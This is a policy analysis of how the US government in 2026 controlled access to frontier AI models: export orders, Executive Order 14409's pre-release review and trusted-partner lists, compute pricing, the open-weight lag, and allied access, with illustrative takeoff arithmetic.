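Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that this makes it less important whether a rule is officially voluntary. The paper discusses Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to have their strongest models assessed before wider release and says that nothing in that process requires a licence. The government could still make the assessment a condition of selling to it. Congress could write it into purchasing law, the White House could add it to the procurement rules, or a single agency could give extra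 credit to bidders that take part. Once most bidders take part, the agency can reject the rest.

FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, developed this way. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for companies selling them cloud services, and later became law. Tillipman also explains how such demands spread to companies without federal contracts. If an accounting firm uses Claude in its work for an agency, the agency can impose a condition on the firm, which then has to ask Anthropic to meet it.

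Companies do push back. In one of Tillipman's own examples, industry narrowed a cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors and delayed it for years. Anthropic's refusal also shows that a developer can give up a contract worth up to $200 million when it objects strongly enough. Losing other customers was the larger threat, and Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer with few customers among defence contractors would have much less to fear.

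### What these powers could do in a takeoff

Export control could interfere directly with recursive self-improvement, because the June order applied to internal deployment as well as to sales. Suppose 40 per cent of a developer's researchers are foreign nationals, and its newest model makes anyone who uses it *s* times as productive as the older models that everyone may still use. If the government bars the foreign researchers from the newest model and nobody else is affected, the developer's research output falls by

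0.4 × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the model doubles productivity, excluding the foreign researchers from it reduces total output by 20 per cent. If it multiplies productivity by ten, the reduction is 36 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that would be lost if they all left. The 40 per cent share of foreign researchers is an invented figure, and the calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, which they are not. If one of those excluded runs the main training system, the work might stop until somebody else learns to do it.

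A developer knows its staff's nationalities, so it wouldn't need to switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did for its customers. But researchers share code and results, and the developer might not be able to keep a controlled model's work away from foreign colleagues. If it stopped using a model that had raised its output tenfold, to avoid breaching the order, it would lose 90 per cent of that output. An official could halt most of a developer's research with one letter, whether to prevent a disaster or because of a misunderstanding. An order against a single company would also let its rivals catch up. At ten times the 2024 pace, they would make about four and a half months' worth of 2024 progress in 14 days, the length of the June order.

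The identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced for their less restricted models would make a nationality rule easier to apply. A developer that had verified every user could shut out foreigners within hours and keep serving Americans. The government would lose less political support at home over such an order, and the order might last longer than two weeks.

Excluding a supplier, by contrast, works only while the government can buy from others. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If one developer pulled far ahead in a takeoff, the Pentagon would hurt itself by giving up that developer's model. The National Security Agency used Mythos Preview in April, weeks after the designation, which suggests that the government would still want such a model. It would then have more reason to compel the developer than to exclude it.

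For a model that the developer sells, the Defense Production Act could then give the government priority for scarce inference compute. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would have stronger grounds to refuse, because the regulations let a company reject a rated order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is a model of this kind. The Commerce Department could override this exception, as it could the others.

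A developer could still go to court, as Anthropic did. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, only 17 days after Anthropic sued. If AI advanced at ten times its 2024 pace, a company that waited 17 days would still lose the equivalent of more than five months of progress at the 2024 pace. The judges in Washington took 200 days to reach their decision, which would be equivalent to about five and a half years of progress.

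## How the White House framework selects early users

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government helps choose who may use a frontier model first. Developers take part voluntarily. Officials worked out the detailed rules with a few large companies over the following two months, and the White House has not published them.

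### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark (a set of secret tests) to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

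A developer that joins can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define "trusted partner", but early access is supposed to promote secure innovation and make critical infrastructure safer.

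Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date for anyone else. The government and a developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely, although press reports often described this as a 30-day review before public release. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, and the cut to 30 reportedly did much to win over sceptical companies.

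Some officials drafting the order wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The signed text is close to that position, since nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so an organisation that officials keep off the partner list has no claim under it.

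The order includes some of the small defenders that critics of Glasswing worried about. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would pay.

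A rural hospital will probably benefit more from Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July under the order. According to MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says*, the clearinghouse collects reported flaws, ranks them and tells defenders which to fix first. The hospital still depends on someone else examining the software it runs.

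### GPT-5.6, the first large test

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. A few days before launch, Sam Altman told his staff that the government had asked for a limited start and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. He wrote that OpenAI had told the government this process was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. He hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

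The request came out of talks with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Although both offices had agreed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman after OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. Altman had reason to take the warning seriously because Lutnick had cut off Fable 5 earlier that month. Anthropic had also worked with the government before launching Fable 5, and officials had reportedly raised no objection when it announced its plans.

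On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This is weaker than what Altman told his staff, because a company can share a list purely for information, whereas approval of each customer gives officials a veto. Altman's version is probably closer to the practice, since he was explaining an unwelcome delay to people who would have to work with it. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* also reported that the White House wanted only government-approved users.

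The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, so the restriction lasted about 12 days, close to what Altman had predicted. Most customers could wait that long. But if AI were developing ten times as fast as in 2024, they would have missed the equivalent of about four months of progress at the 2024 pace.

GPT-5.6 did not go through the finished framework, which was not due until 1 August. Officials were approving individual customers before they had decided which models to cover or how to choose partners. Government approval also spread to lists that developers had drawn up themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report from 17 July that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partners. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House responded that participation was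 voluntary.

Constantin connects this control to Gold Eagle. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws so that several organisations don't scan the same code, and officials can't do that without knowing who has a model capable of scanning it. But they only need a list of users for this, not the power to reject them.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House presented the framework to large AI companies on 4 August. It had sent them a draft and received their corrections, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Even the companies that took part have been working largely from memory.

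Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. One person told Axios that the government's definition amounts to "you know what I mean". Several officials from different parts of the administration review each model. They keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

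The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption. The exemption avoids an unenforceable rule, but it leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Smaller American developers are unsure whether the exemption helps them. Some expect fewer obstacles as they try to catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Few of these developers had a chance to object, because the White House invited only a handful of companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely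 absent and that a coalition from the left and right wants the document published.

Another rule could matter more for recursive self-improvement. According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the framework one of the few arrangements that restrict internal deployment. But the order also requires protection against insiders when a developer gives a model to the government, so the limit may apply to government employees. The unpublished text presumably specifies which employees are covered.

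There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which skills officials fear most. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. A bank or hospital that knew the security requirements could start working to meet them before applying.

### Confusion over the trusted-partner list

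Early access had become valuable by September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called partner status possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and described widespread confusion about it outside the administration. With no criteria to meet, companies could only try to make themselves known to the right people. In June, the law firm A&O Shearman had advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively".

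Companies with Washington offices can follow that advice more easily than a rural hospital can. Anthropic announced a rough rule for choosing most of its second group of Glasswing partners, based on how many people an attack could affect. The government has published no comparable rule for trusted partners.

In August, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that it was unclear whether any foreign governments could qualify as partners. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in late September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them.

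The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved points including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents sharing with foreign governments.

### Who reviews models since October

Under the order, the NSA director formally decides which models are covered, but much of the government's experience in testing frontier models is in a small division of the Commerce Department. The division, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

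Control of the division has been moving to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISSI.

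Two former officials gave a similar account to the Associated Press in November (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The division had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear officials might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

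The offices of Kratsios and Cairncross pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Under the new arrangement, the people who test a model would work for the people who negotiate its release. This could prevent a repeat of June, when one part of the government accepted OpenAI's plan and another objected. But it would also make it easier to bend a technical finding to fit a deal officials have already made. When CAISI still published its results, outside experts could have noticed such a distortion.

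On 4 October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The August framework has no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. Task force members met the signatories of the White House Accord on 3 December and announced dates concerning auditors and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcement did not cover how early users are chosen.

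### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

Critics with different politics call the framework a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Just Security argues that a president can require permission for a product only if a law allows it. It notes that the order cites no such law and expects that courts would quickly stop a mandatory process without one. A request is much harder to stop because a judge has no command to strike down when a developer agrees to delay a model, even if the developer agreed because it feared what would happen if it refused.

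Officials reply that the arrangement is voluntary and not a licensing requirement, according to the Miami Herald. The order supports that description because it leaves release planning to developers, but what happened to GPT-5.6 is harder to reconcile with it.

| Decision | Under the order | GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark | The benchmark was not due until 1 August |
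| Who gets it first? | The developer and the government choose together | Officials approved each customer, according to Altman |
| How long do only they have it? | No limit | About 12 days |
| When does the public get it? | When the developer chooses | After the administration's approval |

In the White House's favour, it sent OpenAI a request rather than an order and gave its approval within two weeks. OpenAI also accepts in principle that government has a role. An executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no laboratory should make such decisions alone. Altman objected to approval of individual customers, but not to every kind of review.

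But OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up after a cabinet secretary warned its chief executive not to proceed without further approval. The secretary had used export controls against a competitor no more than two weeks earlier. The arrangement was voluntary in the sense that OpenAI could have refused, but refusing would have been a large risk for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The critics are right about how the arrangement worked in practice, at least in this case.

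The term "licensing" may imply more protection than the customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 received. An applicant for an ordinary federal licence can usually expect published requirements, a written decision and some way to appeal. These customers had none of those. At most, they had a contract with OpenAI, which could blame the government for the wait. The government's order gives them no right to sue.

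This creates a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one developer's model while approving a rival's because the President's family has invested in the rival. Nothing public indicates that politics influenced the GPT-5.6 list, but outsiders would struggle to detect such influence without criteria or reasons for each choice.

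Published criteria would make such cases easier to spot. If partners had to show that an attack on their systems could endanger many people, a party committee could join only by meeting that test, and officials who admitted one party's committee would have to explain why the other party's failed. Some discretion would remain, because somebody would still have to estimate the danger.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law that permits temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency whose decisions people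 can see and question.

A law could also make matters worse. Just Security warns that making the process mandatory would entrench the companies that helped design it. Court review might come too late, since even Judge Lin's preliminary injunction for Anthropic took longer to obtain than the whole restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted. Restrictions that expire automatically unless a judge extends them would protect excluded users better.

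### A 30-day review during a takeoff

If AI progress were ten times as fast as in 2024, a 30-day review would span as much progress as ten months did then. The length matters less for the model under review, because if nobody changes the model while officials test it, its dangerous abilities stay the same and their findings will still hold when it is released to the public. The Congressional Research Service already questions whether 30 days is long enough to find all the risks, and a more capable model would presumably need more testing.

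Officials would also have more models to test. The average number under review equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each review takes. Suppose three developers each finish a new model every 90 days:

(3 / 90) × 30 = 1

On average, officials have one model to test at a time. If each developer finishes a model every ten days instead, officials will have nine. They could test all nine at once with about nine times the staff, or give each one a ninth of the attention. Developers could also submit only some of their models, but then someone has to decide which ones are safe to leave untested.

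The possible limit on a developer's own staff creates a harder problem. Suppose a new model makes researchers *s* times as productive as the previous one. If they can't use it for 30 days, the developer loses the equivalent of

30 × (1 − 1/*s*)

days of work at the new speed. The loss is 15 days if the model doubles their productivity, and 27 days if it multiplies it by ten. In a voluntary system, the developers closest to a takeoff would have the strongest reason to leave. One that stayed would also have to watch any rival that left pull ahead.

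If staff may keep using the model during testing, the developer loses nothing, but it might finish the successor before officials finish their tests. The public would still get a tested model, but the government would know little about the best model in existence, which only the developer's staff could use. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The request was sensible because an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, but it widens the gap between the models the government has tested and the models developers are using.

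The exemption for open-weight models could make the review useless. If open-weight developers also worked ten times as fast, they would need only about 24 days to make up the eight-month lag that Ee and Kraprayoon estimate. Anyone could then download a model as capable as the one under review before the 30 days ended, and the trusted partners would have had no head start.

The government would gain a great deal from getting access first. Agencies could receive a model up to 30 days before any trusted partner, which during a takeoff could give them a lead of ten months' progress over every other outside user. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during this period but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An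 agency that wants to use a model it is reviewing may have little incentive to finish the review quickly.

Officials could keep up better if they had their own people inside each developer, testing models throughout training. That would take far more money than the government now spends. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The whole sum would pay for the tokens of about 67 OpenAI researchers, at the average use ITPro reported.

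## Price, scarce computing power and the delay before others catch up

Even a user whom no developer or official has excluded may be unable to use the best model much, because somebody has to supply the computing power to run it. Copying the weights onto another machine costs almost nothing, but chips have to do new calculations for every token the model reads or writes, and while they serve one customer they have less capacity for others. After paying once to train the model, the developer also pays for inference compute each time someone uses it.

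Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers also keep part of their hardware for research, so customers compete for the rest.

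### How developers ration a model

The most visible method is price. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, lists prices of $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $1 and $6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The same 100 tasks cost about $359 with Astra and $29 with Luna. At Mythos Preview's prices, the tokens Astra used would have cost about $900.

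OpenAI doubles Astra's input price and raises its output price by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026). A request with 300,000 input tokens therefore costs $6 for input alone, instead of $3 at the normal rate.

Subscribers who use a model heavily usually reach a usage limit instead of being charged more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) described companies giving customers "usage resets", which renew their allowance early, and connected this to stronger competition. A developer with no close rival would have less reason to give customers extra usage.

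AI developers can reserve computing capacity in advance through contracts, such as those Anthropic had made with Amazon, Google and Broadcom by April 2026. Customers can similarly commit to buying a certain amount in exchange for a discount. Zhu (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices for large businesses are mostly confidential, so a small firm can't easily tell how much less a bank pays for the same model.

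A supplier can also favor some customers. Anthropic did so in April when it gave Glasswing partners free credits, and the White House wanted it to favor the government.

Of the ways to allocate access, a published price is the easiest for an outsider to plan around. A hospital can work out what a model would cost and look for the money, but it can do little if access is limited to a private list of customers. If the hospital can't afford the price, it has no way to appeal and can only use a cheaper model or wait for prices to fall.

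### Why prices fall while the best model gets dearer

Most research on AI prices tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. If a new model reaches the same score for less, the price of that capability has fallen, even if no existing model has become cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Depending on the test and the score, the price fell by a factor of nine to 900 per year.

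Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They covered April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*

where *t* is time and the logit is a transformation that stretches out differences between scores close to 0 or 100 per cent. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time when the score stays the same.

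For the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on difficult science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On software engineering the estimate was 4.7, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 0.7 to 32, and a factor below 1 means the price rose. The largest declines were for high scores. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group and only 1.7 in the bottom group.

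Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, so using the best model costs ten times as much as before. They warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. The estimate of 3 to 18 is rough because only five to seven models in their data held the record on each test.

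*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a newer test of reasoning about analog circuits, shows the same pattern within a single year's models. A score of about 88 per cent costs less than $3 for 150 answers, and about 95 per cent costs about $8. The last 3.5 points cost another $20. A customer who needs the hardest answers right therefore pays several times as much for the whole set as one who can accept a few mistakes.

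Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found some evidence against the pessimistic reading. It measured the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time with a budget capped at between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost. The length of those tasks doubled about every three months. So although the best model may be getting more expensive, what AI can do on a modest budget is also improving quickly.

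People disagree about how long high costs will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference is a lasting burden because developers pay for it at every use, whereas they pay for training only once. A reply from Epoch AI accepts this but points out that the cost of any given capability soon drops. That is much more reassuring for a user who can wait a year than for a company whose competitor already has the newest model.

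Researchers also disagree about the size of the drop. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold drop each year, based on the cost of completing tasks rather than the price of tokens. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much slower fall. He estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests, then used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how token prices changed at constant capability. They fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95 per cent interval roughly 10 to 59 per cent), but did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

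Suppose a job costs $1,000 with today's best model, and a small hospital can pay $100. The estimates give it very different waits:

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Wait until the job costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to complete a task | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test with the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
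| Zhu | Posted price per token across the market | 40 per cent | 4.5 years |

The last row assumes that the job always takes the same number of tokens. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from which prices they measure. Epoch's figure describes a buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's covers the whole market. A buyer who stays with one model saves the least, because the posted prices of existing models fell only about 7 per cent a year. The hospital's wait therefore depends partly on whether it has staff who can test new models and switch.

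Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This does not refute Epoch's estimate, because his token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's cost trend and come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he applied to earlier months.

### How far open-weight models trail

Someone who can't buy the best model, or whom a developer has turned away, can run an open-weight one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, it measured the lag from the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

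"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these trials. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher best-estimate score, the delay grew to six months. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a delay of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

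Closed models probably have a larger lead than this. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. Developers also don't always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before launch, and open-weight developers match it four months after launch, the company has a six-month lead.

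The delay is somewhat longer for breaking into computer systems. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

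Later measurements are at the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October, and about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs in September. These tests cover narrower skills than the Capabilities Index, so they don't show that the overall delay has grown since May.

The delay matters little for much ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues judged the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. Open-weight models can also be cheap. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at its developer's prices.

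A model six months behind the most capable ones can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with early access to a restricted model can therefore help attackers who never had it when they publish a patch.

### What a four-month lead is worth in a takeoff

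Epoch's index has lately risen about 15 points a year at the frontier, so a four-month lead should be worth about 5 points, but Epoch measured 8. Most of the difference comes from the lenient standard behind the four-month figure. The stricter standard gives a lead of six months, which is worth 7.5 points.

As an illustration, suppose a takeoff makes the leader's progress ten times faster, or 150 points a year, and the others still reach each of its levels four months later. The gap is then

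150 × 4/12 = 50 points

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the frontier rose about 41 points on that month's version of the index. People who had to wait four months would be further behind the leader than GPT-4 was behind Astra.

The delay stays at four months, though, only if the others eventually move as fast as the leader, for example by copying its methods. If the leader becomes *s* times as fast as today and the followers *f* times, a gap that starts at 5 points grows after *t* years to

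5 + 15(*s* − *f*)*t*

With a leader ten times as fast, the position one year into the takeoff would be as follows. Every number is illustrative.

| What the followers do | Gap after one year | Their delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep today's pace | 140 points | About 11 months |
| Become five times as fast | 80 points | About 6 months |
| Repeat each of the leader's steps four months later | 50 points | 4 months |
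| Become ten times as fast at the same moment | 5 points | 12 days |

The outcome depends far more on the followers' speed than on the size of the initial lead. Starting from the measured 8 points instead of 5 would add only 3 points to the first two rows. Selling the followers access to the leader's best model could move them to a different row, if they could get enough computing power to use it.

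Points on the index are a rough measure of what such a gap would mean. In Zhu's study, removing six tests whose questions might have leaked into models' training data barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of his three statistical methods it roughly halved the part of the price decline that came from rising capability. Zhu used his own scale, but it draws on scores that Epoch collects, so the order of models on Epoch's index is probably also more reliable than the distances between them. Nobody has observed a gap of 50 points between a leader and its followers, and we can't infer from the number what the leader's model could do.

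A takeoff could also pull the two price trends further apart. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability to better algorithms. If AI researchers made those gains ten times faster, four months would bring

3^(10 × 4/12) ≈ 39

so a job that cost $1,000 at the start would cost about $26, provided that suppliers passed on the savings. Meanwhile the capacity to run agents, growing at its 2026 rate of 4.6 times a year, would increase only about 1.7 times. The public could soon afford the model that had been the best when the takeoff began, while customers and the leader's own researchers competed for the limited hardware that could run the newest one.

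## How countries outside the United States obtain access

The US government can stop a developer from supplying the best model to a foreign government, even one with the money to buy it and the hardware to run it. In 2026 even close allies needed an invitation from the developer, which the US government could overrule.

### How long allies waited for Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before its launch in April. On 1 June, Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* still described the British government as the only known user outside the United States. Chatham House had counted a few other European bodies as users, so there were probably slightly more. The AI Security Institute could offer developers its skill at finding weaknesses in models in return for access, and it can't fine them for what it finds.

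The AI Act empowers the European Union's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The office's powers cover only evaluation, so they don't entitle a European hospital or bank to use a model for its own defence.

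The EU wanted Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Anthropic needed special permission from the US government to share the model, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but they still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while the agency used the model. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June included some from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic allarga l’accesso a Mythos anche all'Europa (e l’Italia)*. European banks had good reason to want access. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned that attackers might soon need half an hour, instead of weeks, to identify a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it.

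Under the June order, neither Australian security agencies nor Australians working on AI in the United States could use Mythos, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he restored access to American organisations first.

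ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, about 15 weeks after Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds, citing one unnamed person, that Britain's institute did not get it either, despite its early access to Mythos Preview. The EU had less trouble with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the EU on cyber defence since the spring, and that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra in the month of its release.

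A buyer that has to negotiate for each new version falls further behind when versions appear more often. If each negotiation takes *D* days and a new version appears every *P* days, the buyer is about *D*/*P* versions behind when it gets access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5, and ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came about 93 days after that model's release:

93 / 84 ≈ 1.1

If versions appeared ten times as often and the talks took just as long, ENISA would be 11 versions behind. An agreement that covered all future versions would remove most of this delay, unless the US government insisted on approving each one.

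### Leicht's argument that access will narrow

In May 2026, a month before the order, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would soon become scarce and selective. He expected new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders in the United States and perhaps a few abroad, and then to companies that passed strict identity checks. Everyone else might get only products built on the models, such as chatbots and coding tools.

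Leicht expected stricter checks on customers and conditions that depend on where they live, partly because developers and officials fear misuse, spies stealing weights from badly protected foreign data centres, and competitors using distillation to copy a model within months. A developer can't earn back its research costs if its lead lasts only half a year.

Later events support roughly half of Leicht's argument. Mythos 5.1 went first to American organisations, and Anthropic now uses classifiers to check for signs of distillation. But OpenAI made GPT-5.6 broadly available in July, and in September foreign companies could buy Fable 5.1 through the ordinary interface. Leicht underestimated how far safeguards would let developers sell a dangerous model to customers they didn't know. Foreign customers mostly couldn't use the advanced cyber capabilities, but they had access to the other frontier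 capabilities except during the weeks when the June order was in force.

Leicht's second reason is the shortage of computing power. Because each extra user takes up scarce chips, even a market as large as the EU can't count on being served the way it could with ordinary software. Leicht thought the United States might eventually give American companies first claim on the tokens American models produce.

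Chips remained scarce, but by December the government had not given domestic companies priority. Developers relied largely on price to allocate access, and a hospital in Nairobi is much less likely than one in Boston to be able to pay the same price. Leicht's prediction about American priority therefore remains untested. It would matter far more in a takeoff, when a developer's own researchers would also want the chips.

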